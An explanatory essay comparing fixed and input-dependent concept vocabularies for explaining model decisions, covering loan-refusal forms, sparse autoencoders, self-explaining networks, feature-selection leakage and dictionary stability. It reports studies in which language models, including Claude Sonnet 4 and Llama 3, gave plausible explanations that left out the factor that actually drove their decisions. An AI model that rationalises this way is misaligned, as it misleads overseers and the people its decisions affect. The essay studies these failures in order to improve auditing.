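# Fixed and input-dependent concept vocabularies in explanations of model decisions

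## How an explanation's concepts can be fixed or change with the input

An explanation of a machine-learning model's decision describes, in terms a person can follow, what led the model to its output. Every explanation draws on a set of concepts, called its *concept vocabulary*, which might be a list of standard reasons, a set of directions inside a neural network, a collection of past cases, or the words of English. A *fixed vocabulary* stays the same for every input after training. With an *input-dependent vocabulary*, the model or a tool attached to it produces the concepts separately for each input, so two decisions' explanations may share no concepts. Researchers build both kinds, and the choice affects what someone checking the model can do with the explanations.

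When lenders in the United States refuse a loan, they must give the applicant specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes sample notices for this purpose. Form C-1 in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists 23 reasons to tick, including "Length of employment", "Bankruptcy" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income", followed by a line for "Other". If the lender refused the loan because the applicant's debts were high, it can explain the decision by ticking one reason on the list.

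The alternative is a paragraph written about the particular applicant. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on synthetic applications and write out their reasoning. One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, describing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither paragraph gave religion as a reason. A tick next to "Excessive obligations" on a fixed list would also have left religion out, so neither format is much better on a single case.

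With a thousand ticked forms, an auditor can count how often each reason comes up and see whether that has changed since last year. An auditor who also has the applicants' records can check whether one group gets the "Excessive obligations" tick at lower debt ratios than everyone else, which can expose a bias that the form has no box for. If the explanations are a thousand written paragraphs instead, the auditor must first decide which paragraphs give the same reason. That amounts to building a fixed list after the fact and sorting the texts into it.

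The sorting also has errors. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to do it, and the model agreed with the consensus of human readers 84% of the time on a sample of 100. They found the religion effect by drawing up candidate concepts, making two versions of each application per concept, and counting how often the decision flipped, not by reading paragraphs. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

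### Atoms, codes and what they leave out

Many explanation methods look inside the network instead of at its stated reasons. When a network processes an input x, each layer produces a vector of numbers, the *activation* h(x). Single entries of that vector rarely mean much by themselves, so a vocabulary for activations consists of other vectors of the same length. Each of these is an *atom*, and ideally it stands for one concept that a person can name. The *code* a(x) is the list of weights saying how much of each atom the input uses. With the atoms as the columns of a matrix D, a fixed vocabulary gives

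h(x) ≈ D a(x)

The matrix D is the same for every input x, and only the code changes. If atom 12 stands for high debt and atom 40 for a short time in the job, a loan application with weights 0.8 and 0.3 on those two atoms and zero on the rest has a two-term explanation, even when the dictionary holds many thousands of atoms. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same formula with a constant vector added and every atom scaled to length 1. The scaling matters because doubling an atom and halving its weight leaves the sum unchanged, so the weights can't be interpreted until the atoms' lengths are fixed.

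The sign ≈ allows for a *residual*, h(x) − D a(x), which is the part of the activation that the vocabulary leaves unexplained. The residual is rarely zero, and *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that learned dictionaries generally fail to reconstruct their inputs accurately. Its size depends on who chose the atoms and why. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) compared two dictionaries for pictures of handwritten digits. Their atoms describe the picture rather than an activation, but the arithmetic is the same. A dictionary of 800 atoms learned from the digits left a mean squared error of 0.017. A dictionary of about 10,000 atoms built from a formula, which are easier to read and each have a known angle, size and position, left 0.032, nearly twice the error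 with about twelve times as many atoms.

Schnake and colleagues then add the residual back as one extra atom that belongs to that picture alone, so that the sum is exact and the classifier's decision stays the same. Their explanations therefore consist of fixed atoms plus one unnamed atom that depends on the input.

An input-dependent vocabulary goes the whole way:

h(x) ≈ D(x) a(x)

With an input-dependent vocabulary, a network computes the atoms from the input as well as the weights. This can improve the fit because the atoms adapt to each case. But if two applicants each have a weight of 0.8 on atom 12, those weights now refer to two different vectors. The vectors may still mean the same thing, but the equation doesn't guarantee it, so someone has to show it separately.

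### Four arrangements, from least to most freedom

Between a wholly fixed list and a wholly free one there is a range of designs, and it helps to sort them into four.

1. **Fixed atoms, changing codes.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few atoms from a large learned dictionary; *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes its use on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts concepts that people have named and labelled, such as "stable employment", and then computes its answer from those predictions. The ticked loan form belongs here as well.

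2. **A fixed store, with selection that depends on the input.** A prototype network keeps some training examples, or parts of them, and explains a new case by the stored ones it most resembles. Query-dependent attention can work on a store in a similar way: the network computes a query vector from the input and weights the stored items by how well they match it. Anyone can inspect the whole store in advance. The selecting is harder to inspect, since a deep network may do it, whereas a standard SAE gets its code from one linear step and a simple cut-off.

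3. **Concept vectors computed from the input.** A concept embedding model (CEM) keeps the named concepts of a bottleneck but represents each by a vector computed from the input. "Stable employment" then appears in every applicant's explanation with a different vector behind it each time. Attention inside a language model usually falls here too, because the items it weights are parts of the input, and their vectors come from the input.

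4. **Free text written for each input.** A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, is a pair of language models, one turning an activation into text and the other turning the text back into an activation. Atoms and codes are gone, but a residual survives: the gap between the original activation and the rebuilt one. A loan officer's paragraph is free text without even that, since no second model rebuilds anything from it.

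Self-explaining neural networks, which Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe in their review *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), use the same short list of concepts for every input but weight those concepts differently each time. They compute an answer as f(x) = θ(x)ᵀc(x), where c(x) holds the concept scores and θ(x) holds the weights that turn them into an answer. A network computes the weights from the input, so a missed payment might count heavily against one applicant and barely affect another. Training includes a penalty that pushes the model to behave like a simple linear rule around each input. Marcinkevičs and Vogt therefore call such models locally interpretable, meaning that the weights explain this case and similar ones, but not necessarily very different ones.

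*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents Concept Lens, a method that combines free text with fixed vectors. Given a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, a language model generates phrases for concepts it might be representing, such as "black hole". The method then inserts each phrase into the same carrier text, which goes on to state that the capital of France is Paris, and derives the phrase's vector from the activations over that statement. It scores each phrase by how closely the direction of its vector matches that of the original activation. The proposed phrases depend on the prompt, but "black hole" gets the same vector whichever prompt suggested it, because the carrier text never changes.

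### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can convince its readers and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. The paragraph about the insurmountable debt ratio is plausible, but it doesn't explain why that applicant was rejected when a near-identical one was not. An explanation that fits the decision without describing what produced it is a *rationalisation*.

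Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate how easily a test can mistake a useful explanation for a faithful one. In their example, a system highlights words in a text as the reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random nouns and verbs when the answer is right, and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using this system would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness, since a person who could recognise the model's true reasons would not need the explanation. They are equally strict about models whose designers call them interpretable by construction. On that view, a concept bottleneck has to pass the same tests as any other model.

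Under one condition drawn from earlier work, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Applying this condition requires a way to tell whether two explanations are similar, which depends on their vocabularies. Two codes over the same atoms can be compared by subtraction. For two paragraphs, or two codes whose atoms have changed, the tester must first choose a measure of similarity, and the result may depend on that choice.

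No test can conclusively show whether an explanation is faithful. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process, so they rely on proxies. These proxies make different assumptions, and their results vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation simplifies and so will be wrong somewhere.

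### Five tests

Five questions decide how useful a vocabulary is to someone overseeing a model.

- *Stability* asks whether the same concepts return after retraining and keep their meaning from one input to another. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the retraining half exact for dictionaries: independent trainings on unlimited data should yield nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from the order and sign of the atoms. It calls this a "bare minimum" for high-stakes uses.
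- *Auditability* asks whether an outsider can check the explanations, before or after deployment, against a stated standard. A regulator can read all 23 reasons on a form before any lender uses it. Nobody can read paragraphs that do not exist yet, though one can test the model that will write them.
- *Comparison across cases* asks whether the same weight or word in two explanations means that the same consideration played the same part in both decisions.
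- *Anomaly detection* asks whether an odd explanation reliably points to an odd input or decision. This requires a record of what is normal. With fixed atoms the warning signs are a rarely used atom, a strange combination or an unusually large residual. With text, someone must define what counts as strange.
- *Resistance to rationalisation* asks how hard it is for the system to produce a fitting explanation that leaves out the real cause. The paired loan applications are a test of this kind: change one thing, see whether the decision changes, then see whether the explanation cites the thing.

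A vocabulary can pass some of these tests and fail others. The form makes explanations easy to compare, because every lender ticks from the same printed words, but it does almost nothing to prevent rationalisation.

### The case for each side

A fixed list of concepts can lack the one that mattered to a decision. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (CFPB, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm that refuses a loan because of the applicant's profession. The closest reason on the form is "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and a lender might sincerely believe that profession matters because of future income. The CFPB concluded that ticking that box would still likely break the law, because the reason given must be the factor the lender actually used. The lender has to add the missing reason by changing the form or writing it in under "Other".

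Learned dictionaries also have gaps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that sparse autoencoders miss concepts unpredictably, and that a person or another model must still work out what each dictionary atom means, whereas text can be read directly. Gong and colleagues measured coverage on 2,400 prompts where a model had to infer an unstated phrase. Averaged over five models, a method with a predefined list of concepts placed the right phrase among its top ten readings for 21.7% of prompts. Concept Lens did so for 36.6% or 54.5%, depending on which single-word readout it started from. Letting the input suggest the vocabulary, as Concept Lens does, clearly helped but still left gaps. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, the scoring step put it in the top ten for at least 80% of prompts on every model, so many of the remaining misses happened because the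 language model that suggests candidates never proposed the right phrase.

The main complaint about vocabularies that change with the input is that they have no obvious common scale. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they counted how often their generated texts mentioned that a model suspected it was being tested. They warn that a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes this 20% of the time, and they recommend using the rates only to compare conditions. They also concede that the model writing the text could infer things that the activation does not contain. An SAE is less able to make such inferences because it is a much simpler operation.

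Defenders of changing vocabularies can reply that a scale can be added later. Concept Lens gets one from its carrier text, and Arcuschin and colleagues got a rough one from a language model that sorted paragraphs. Defenders can also question the scale of a fixed dictionary, because its weights are comparable only if atom 12 means the same thing in every case where it appears. That is a fairly safe assumption for a box on a printed form, but it takes experiments to find out whether it holds for an atom that a network learned by itself.

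## What proofs show about explanations that change with the input

Some facts about input-dependent vocabularies can be proved from the two formulas already given, h(x) ≈ D(x) a(x) for an activation and f(x) = θ(x)ᵀc(x) for a decision. If D(x) and θ(x) can depend on the input in any way, both formulas can hold exactly even when the explanation contains no information, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the explanation is good.

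### Two explanations that always fit

Suppose a method may choose any atoms for each input. It can take a single atom, the activation itself scaled to length 1, and give it a weight equal to the activation's length:

D(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖ and a(x) = ‖h(x)‖

The product is h(x), so the residual is zero, and the explanation has only one term. Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how small its residual is and how few atoms each input needs. This solution scores as well as possible on both, even though it only restates the activation.

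A fixed dictionary can do something similar by storing whole training examples as atoms. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposes judging dictionaries by description length (the length of the message needed to convey the data) instead of by the number of atoms in use. On handwritten digits, atoms for line segments scored better on this measure than atoms for memorised digits. The one-atom solution also scores badly, because the message has to include a new atom for each activation, and that atom is as long as the activation itself.

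For decisions, the corresponding trick is to set

θ(x) = f(x) c(x)/‖c(x)‖²

Taking the dot product of the weights f(x)c(x)/‖c(x)‖² with c(x) cancels ‖c(x)‖² and leaves f(x), whatever the concepts mean. For example, if a loan model gives a score of 0.9 and the two concept scores are (1, 2), the weights are (0.18, 0.36), and the contributions 0.18 and 0.72 add up to 0.9. If the concept scores are replaced with random numbers, such as (2, −1), the weights become (0.36, −0.18), and the contributions still add up to 0.9. The construction fails only when every concept score is zero.

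Many other weights fit. With concept scores of (1, 2), the weights (2.9, −1) and (−0.1, 0.5) both give 0.9. Under (2.9, −1), the first concept counts for the applicant and the second against, while (−0.1, 0.5) reverses this. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) concede in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* that, without further constraints, their own design is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep neural network.

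### The same code for different activations

Suppose two applicants have activations (3, 4) and (4, 3), and a method builds a separate pair of axes for each applicant, with the first axis pointing along the activation. The first applicant's axes are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the second's are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Each activation has length 5 and lies along its own first axis, so both applicants get the code (5, 0). Anyone who logs only the codes sees two identical cases, although the activations are about 1.4 apart.

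Multiplying each code by its own atoms fixes this and gives back (3, 4) and (4, 3). Another way is to write the second activation in the first applicant's axes, where it becomes (4.8, −1.4). It is then about 1.4 away from (5, 0), the same distance as between the original activations. Distances and angles are now meaningful. Comparisons between the atoms themselves are meaningful too. The two first axes have a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. In a concept embedding model, the same calculation would show how far the vector behind "stable employment" moves from one applicant to the next.

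This works only if someone has kept the atoms for each case. With ten atoms and activations of 4,000 numbers, that means storing 40,000 numbers per case in addition to the ten weights. It also doesn't recover any concept names, since the vector (3, 4) is just the activation that needed explaining. To say which concept the two applicants differ in, an auditor needs a fixed vocabulary, meaning named directions that are the same for both applicants.

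### Making the weights change slowly

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's answer to the problem of free weights is to tie them to the concepts. For every input x₀ there must be a neighbourhood and a number L such that every x in the neighbourhood satisfies

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖c(x) − c(x₀)‖

Near x₀, the weights can therefore change only if the concept scores change, and by at most L times as much. This blocks the trick above wherever the decision changes but the concept scores don't, because the weights then can't change either.

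In practice, training uses a penalty that approximates this condition:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

Here ∇f(x) describes how the decision responds to small changes in the input, and J(x) does the same for the concept scores. A decision can shift because the concept scores shift or because the weights do. The penalty subtracts the part due to the concept scores, leaving the part due to the weights. It reduced accuracy only slightly on handwritten digits, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also compare two people from COMPAS, a dataset of US reoffending risk scores, who differ only in recorded race. With the penalty, the explanations for the two were consistent with each other.

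The condition limits the weights only among similar inputs and only relative to the concepts, so if the concept scores jump around at random, the weights can too. The penalty is weaker than the condition because it misses changes in the weights that cancel out in the decision. For example, if the concept scores stay at (1, 2), the weights can move from (2.9, −1) to (−0.1, 0.5) while the decision stays at 0.9. The penalty is zero throughout, even though the first weight has gone from positive to negative and the second from negative to positive.

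Nothing keeps the concept scores themselves stable either. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on handwritten digits, then looked for small changes to an image that would alter its concept scores but not its predicted label. They could move the concept scores of a 9 close to those of a 2 while the model still classified it as a 9 and the weights barely changed. Across the test set, altered images tended to be closer in concept scores to some image of a different digit than ordinary images are to their nearest neighbour of the same digit.

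Zheng and colleagues got a similar result with a prototype network whose weights are constant after training. Constant weights satisfy the stability condition perfectly, but the attack still worked. They suggest requiring the concept scores to be stable as well. This seems the obvious next step, though it would not show whether each score measures the concept it is named for.

### A rulebook that people can read in advance

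A different approach lets the network choose only from a fixed set of rules. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, which makes a decision in three steps. One network predicts named concepts from the input. Another network, the selector, uses the same input to pick a rule from a learned rulebook. Plain logic then evaluates the rule on the predicted concepts. Each rule, such as "stable employment and no bankruptcy", lists which concepts must be present and which must be absent, and ignores the rest. If the rule holds, the answer is yes.

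This looks very transparent, but the paper contains a proof that it need not be. Suppose the rulebook has these three rules:

- a rule that ignores every concept, and so always gives yes
- a rule that requires every concept to be present
- a rule that requires every concept to be absent

The selector can answer yes by picking the rule that ignores every concept. It can answer no by picking the "all present" rule if at least one concept is missing, or the "all absent" rule if none are missing. So it can give either answer to any input, whatever the concepts are. Debot and colleagues present this as a strength because poor concepts don't limit accuracy, but they acknowledge that with such rules the selector's choice is just a proxy for the answer.

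Real selectors seem to carry information of their own. In one test, models had to add two digits after researchers removed the concepts for 0 and 1. A concept bottleneck with a neural network on top got 72.5% right, while the Memory Reasoner got 94.7%. The concepts no longer contained everything needed for the sum, so at least some of the difference must have come through the selector, which sees the whole image.

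One remedy is to train the rules to be *prototypes* of the cases they apply to. During training, each rule is scored on how well it matches the concepts of the case at hand. Each concept multiplies the score by 1 if the rule has it right, 0 if the rule has it wrong, and one half if the rule ignores it. With 12 concepts, a rule that ignores everything scores one half to the twelfth power, or 1 in 4,096, so training strongly discourages it. But the score applies only when the correct answer is yes. When the answer is no, the selector can pick any rule that the case fails. In lending, the score would therefore apply to approvals but not to refusals, which are the decisions lenders have to explain.

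The rulebook's main advantage is that people can check the model before anyone uses it. For example, a lender's rulebook might contain two rules, "stable employment" and "stable employment and no bankruptcy". Whichever rule the selector picks, nobody without stable employment gets a loan, and everyone with stable employment and no bankruptcy gets one. For applicants with stable employment and a bankruptcy, the decision depends only on which rule the selector picks. A program can work this out by trying every choice the selector could make.

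Debot and colleagues verified that a model that predicts hair type from photographs of celebrities using 12 concepts never predicts wavy hair for someone it has classified as bald, because every rule that can produce that prediction requires "not bald". The proof covers every photograph the model could be given, which testing cannot do. It doesn't cover mistakes about baldness, since it starts from the predicted concepts. The Deep Concept Reasoner, an earlier model, can't be checked this way because it generates a new rule for each input and so has no fixed set of rules to check.

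### How a choice of features can give the answer away

Many explanations pick out the parts of the input that mattered, such as a few pixels or words. The features are fixed, and only the selection depends on the input. A common design trains a selector, which chooses the features, together with a predictor, which predicts the answer from those features alone. If the predictor is accurate, the chosen features would seem to be the important ones.

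Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed how badly this can go wrong in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They trained an existing method called L2X to classify handwritten digits from one selected pixel per image. It was 96% accurate, even though no single pixel contains enough information for that. The selector had identified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the choice of pixel, using roughly one position for each digit. When a separate predictor classified the same pixels by their values, accuracy fell to 11.4%, about what guessing among ten digits would give.

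They also proved that training rewards this. If the input determines the answer and there are at least as many features as possible answers, the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor, penalized for each selected feature, selects at most one feature per input. A related proof shows that the selector can omit features that determine which other features matter. For example, in patients with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, calls for looking at a heart scan, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. The selector can show the scan or the X-ray and leave out troponin, because the predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives.

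A self-explaining network produces a linear model for each input, and Jethani and colleagues note that the weights of that model can carry a hidden answer in the same way. The same is true of contextual explanation networks, which also generate a simple model for each input.

Their fix, REAL-X, trains the predictor on randomly chosen features so that it cannot learn the selector's code. This helps a lot. On digits, REAL-X's selections kept 86.7% accuracy under the separate predictor. But a selector with access to the whole input can also pick real features that happen to push a predictor toward the right answer, even if the predictor hasn't learned the code. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give the example of a review that calls the day terrible and the film not great. A selector can detect the verdict on the film and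 then highlight "terrible", which is the stronger sign of a bad review even though it describes the day.

By their definition, an explanation *encodes* if the selector's choice of features gives information about the answer beyond what the features' values give. In one of their test cases, a, b and c are coin flips. If c is 1, the answer copies a nine times out of ten, and if c is 0, it copies b nine times out of ten. Suppose the selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never shows c. Someone who sees only that a is 1 should put the chance that the answer is 1 at 70%, because half the time the answer depends on b instead. Someone who also knows how the selector works can put it at 90%, because showing a reveals that c is 1.

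Puli and colleagues proved that two standard ways of scoring explanations, ROAR and FRESH, give this selector a perfect score. EVAL-X, the separate predictor from 2021, does better because only explanations that don't encode can reach its maximum score. Below that maximum, it can still rank an explanation that encodes above one that doesn't. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an easy way to exploit this weakness, in which ten-word explanations of film reviews, built from little more than the predicted label, reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X. Puli and colleagues' own score subtracts a penalty for the extra information in the selection, and they used it to find that REAL-X also encodes.

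Explanation methods can also mislead without a trained selector. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) studied popular methods such as SHAP and LIME, which score each feature by its effect on one chosen answer. Keeping only the top-scoring features removes the evidence against that answer. In their example, a patient's notes imply a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but the chance appears to be 80% if the explanation drops "denies" from "denies chest pain". They proved that if a method uses the true label to choose the features, the selected features can predict the label better than the full input. Using the model's predicted label instead removes this effect on average, but an individual explanation can still make the prediction look too certain.

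### What it takes to select without leaking

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) worked out exactly when a feature selection avoids label and feature leakage, in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*. Their example has two features that are each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum.

| First feature | Second feature | What the explanation shows | Answer |
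|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first feature is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second feature is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second feature is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The explanations show only three of the eight values, yet anyone who knows the scheme can always recover both features and the answer. Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selection leaks nothing if and only if the chance of showing a given set of features depends only on the values of those features. The explanations in the table break this rule. The second feature is 1 in both of the top two rows, but only one row's explanation shows it. That choice depends on the value of the first feature, which the same explanation hides.

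Under this condition, a method that must show exactly one of two features has to choose between them without using the input, provided every combination of values can occur. The probability of showing each feature may depend only on that feature's value, and the two probabilities must add up to 1. If the first feature changes and the second stays the same, the second probability can't change, so the first can't either. Both probabilities are therefore constant.

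When an explanation shows more than one feature, only the first has to be chosen without looking at the input. SUWR, a method from Oosterhuis and colleagues, picks the first feature using the same probabilities for every input, then uses its value to choose the next one, and so on. It never removes a feature it has chosen. The selection varies from case to case, but each choice depends only on what the explanation has already shown.

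One test for leakage compares a method's accuracy with the best that any leak-free selection could reach. On a problem with ten features, L2X, REAL-X and two other methods all exceeded that limit, which is possible only by leaking. SUWR did not exceed it, and avoiding leakage didn't seem to hurt its performance elsewhere. In one benchmark where an eleventh feature determines which others matter, SUWR scored 0.810 on unseen data (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.748 for REAL-X and 0.818 for a predictor given exactly the right features.

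Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) use a less strict standard in *Hide&Seek* and list REAL-X as free of leakage. They are concerned about predictors that learn to interpret the blanks. In their example, a café's profit depends on hot chocolate on cold days and on iced drinks on warm days, so temperature always matters. If the selector replaces the temperature with 0 on every warm day, the predictor can learn that 0 means "warm", and temperature disappears from the explanation on those days. Hide&Seek fills the blanks with random values instead, so that they no longer stand out. The guarantee requires random values that fit the features left in place. In practice, the method draws each value separately, which takes less computation, and Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments.

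The two camps measure different things. Random filling stops the predictor from reading a code, but the selector in Hide&Seek receives the whole input, so hidden features can still influence which features it marks as important. The stricter standard is the relevant one for someone who has to judge a decision from the explanation alone, because they would want to know if a hidden feature shaped the selection.

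Language models have the same problem when they pick out the reasons for their own decisions. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3, Meta's open language model, short reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment and for *all* the words it had relied on. When a review called the day resplendent and the film hollow, the model listed only "hollow", or only "resplendent" if the reversal was added. In more than 70% of cases, it named the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. They leave open how to extend their definition to free-text explanations, which need not be selected from the input.

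## Stability experiments on learned dictionaries

Weights on learned atoms can be compared only to the extent that the atoms are stable. Researchers test stability in two ways. They retrain the dictionary and look for the same atoms, because the original ones might be an accident of one training run. They also hold an atom's vector fixed, change the text around it, and check whether it still tracks the same concept, because an atom's meaning might change from one input to the next.

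### How a sparse autoencoder learns its atoms

An SAE has an *encoder*, which turns an activation into a code, and a *decoder*, which turns the code back into an approximate activation ĥ(x):

a(x) = σ(W h(x) + b)

ĥ(x) = D a(x) + d

The columns of D are the atoms, and each row of W is a detector for one atom. Multiplying that row by the activation gives the atom a score, and the function σ sets most of the scores to zero. The vectors b and d are constant.

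Training starts from random numbers in W and D. The SAE then processes activations from a large body of text, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and an optimiser keeps adjusting W, D, b and d to reduce a loss:

‖h(x) − ĥ(x)‖² + α(a₁(x) + a₂(x) + …)

The left-hand term is the squared length of the residual. The rest penalizes the code's nonnegative weights, pushing most of them to exactly zero, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training also keeps every atom at length 1, because longer atoms with smaller weights would reduce the penalty without using fewer atoms.

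Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and limit the number of atoms directly. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps the k highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU uses a separate learned cut-off for each atom. All of these methods train for accurate reconstruction from few atoms, and no term in the loss measures whether an atom stands for a concept or whether another run would find the same atom.

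### Matching atoms between two runs

Two runs list their atoms in different orders, so atom 12 in one dictionary might correspond to atom 9,000 in the other. Researchers match atoms by cosine similarity and usually count two as a match at 0.7 or above, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Two random directions would almost never be that similar. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, put the average absolute cosine similarity of random directions in a 512-dimensional space at about 0.035. Still, 0.7 is a fairly loose standard, because at that value only about half of one atom's squared length lies along the other.

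To match atoms between two dictionaries, some researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every atom exactly one partner and maximizes total similarity. Others match each atom to the most similar atom in the other dictionary, even if two atoms end up with the same partner. In practice the two methods find nearly the same matches.

### Which atoms come back

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They counted an atom as shared if its detector and its decoder vector both matched the same counterpart at 0.7 or more. On Pythia 160M, a small research model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 atoms each shared 42% of them. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 atoms shared 30%.

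Many of the unshared atoms seemed to represent clear concepts. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. Even with nine runs, about 35% of a dictionary's atoms appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries. So an auditor could find a clear, well-described concept that a colleague using the same tools on the same model would miss.

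In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each atom reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each SAE had 16,384 atoms and used 64 per token, and again only the starting weights differed. For each atom in one reference run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match. On average, an atom had a match in about 75% of them. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder vectors had to match.

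Atoms returned in 75% of runs on average, but the rate varied widely among them. About 52% were *stable*, returning in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, returning in at most 5%. Given that average, the remaining 38% must have returned in roughly 60% of runs.

Unstable atoms were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable atoms, and more often responded to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable atoms and 11.3% of those of stable atoms, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the descriptions of unstable atoms and 32.0% of those of stable atoms. OpenAI's GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable atoms with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

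To compare how much stable and unstable atoms matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set some atoms' weights to zero and rebuilt the activations. Unstable atoms are active less often and more weakly, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the unstable atoms barely affected the reconstruction, and GPT-2's predictions of the next token got only slightly worse when it ran on the rebuilt activations. Removing a quarter as many stable atoms did much more damage.

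This is reassuring about ordinary text, since the atoms that contribute most are largely the ones that reappear, but less so for anomaly detection, where a rarely used atom is one of the things to look for. An atom that is active on one token in 500 can't affect an average much, even if it matters a great deal on that token.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable atoms disappeared, but the automatic descriptions could still score highly. A high-scoring description is therefore weak evidence that an atom reflects anything the model learned. Recurrence across runs is better evidence, which makes retraining worthwhile, although it doesn't show that the description is right.

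### When only the subspace returns

An atom can be missing from a new dictionary even though that dictionary covers the same region of activation space. Two SAEs can represent the same region with different atoms, just as two map grids set at different angles can both give coordinates for every place.

Gerasimov and colleagues identified the main directions spanned by all the unstable atoms from one run. Those directions also accounted well for the unstable atoms of other runs, so the subspace containing these atoms stayed much the same even though the individual atoms changed.

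The researchers then built artificial data where the true atoms were known. Eighty atoms pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and another 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the atoms in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So crowding into a small subspace is enough to make atoms unstable. The researchers note that this doesn't prove every unstable atom in a real model arises this way.

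What an auditor can rely on depends on how many dictionaries there are to compare:

- If an atom returns in nearly every run, the auditor can cite it by itself, once someone has checked its description.
- If an atom rarely returns, the auditor can say that the activation had a component in the shared subspace, but shouldn't treat the atom's label as a distinct reason for the decision. This says fairly little, since the unstable atoms in GPT-2 effectively span about 60% as many dimensions as the activation has.
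- With a single dictionary and no retraining, the auditor doesn't know which atoms are stable, so neither the atom nor the subspace is safe to cite. Low activity and a description about word fragments are useful warning signs, but they are no substitute for another run.

An auditor could also freeze one dictionary, so that atom 12 would be the same vector in every case. Counts from this year and last year would then be comparable, as long as the model itself hadn't changed. But freezing doesn't help an outsider reproduce the findings or make the atom less arbitrary. Reproducibility also depends on what the auditor wants to reproduce. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, studied networks that solve physics equations and found that atoms from different SAE runs had an average similarity of only about 0.35. However, when they retrained the physics networks, the concentration of an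 atom's effect on the solution stayed stable.

### More data and other remedies

In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable atoms fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

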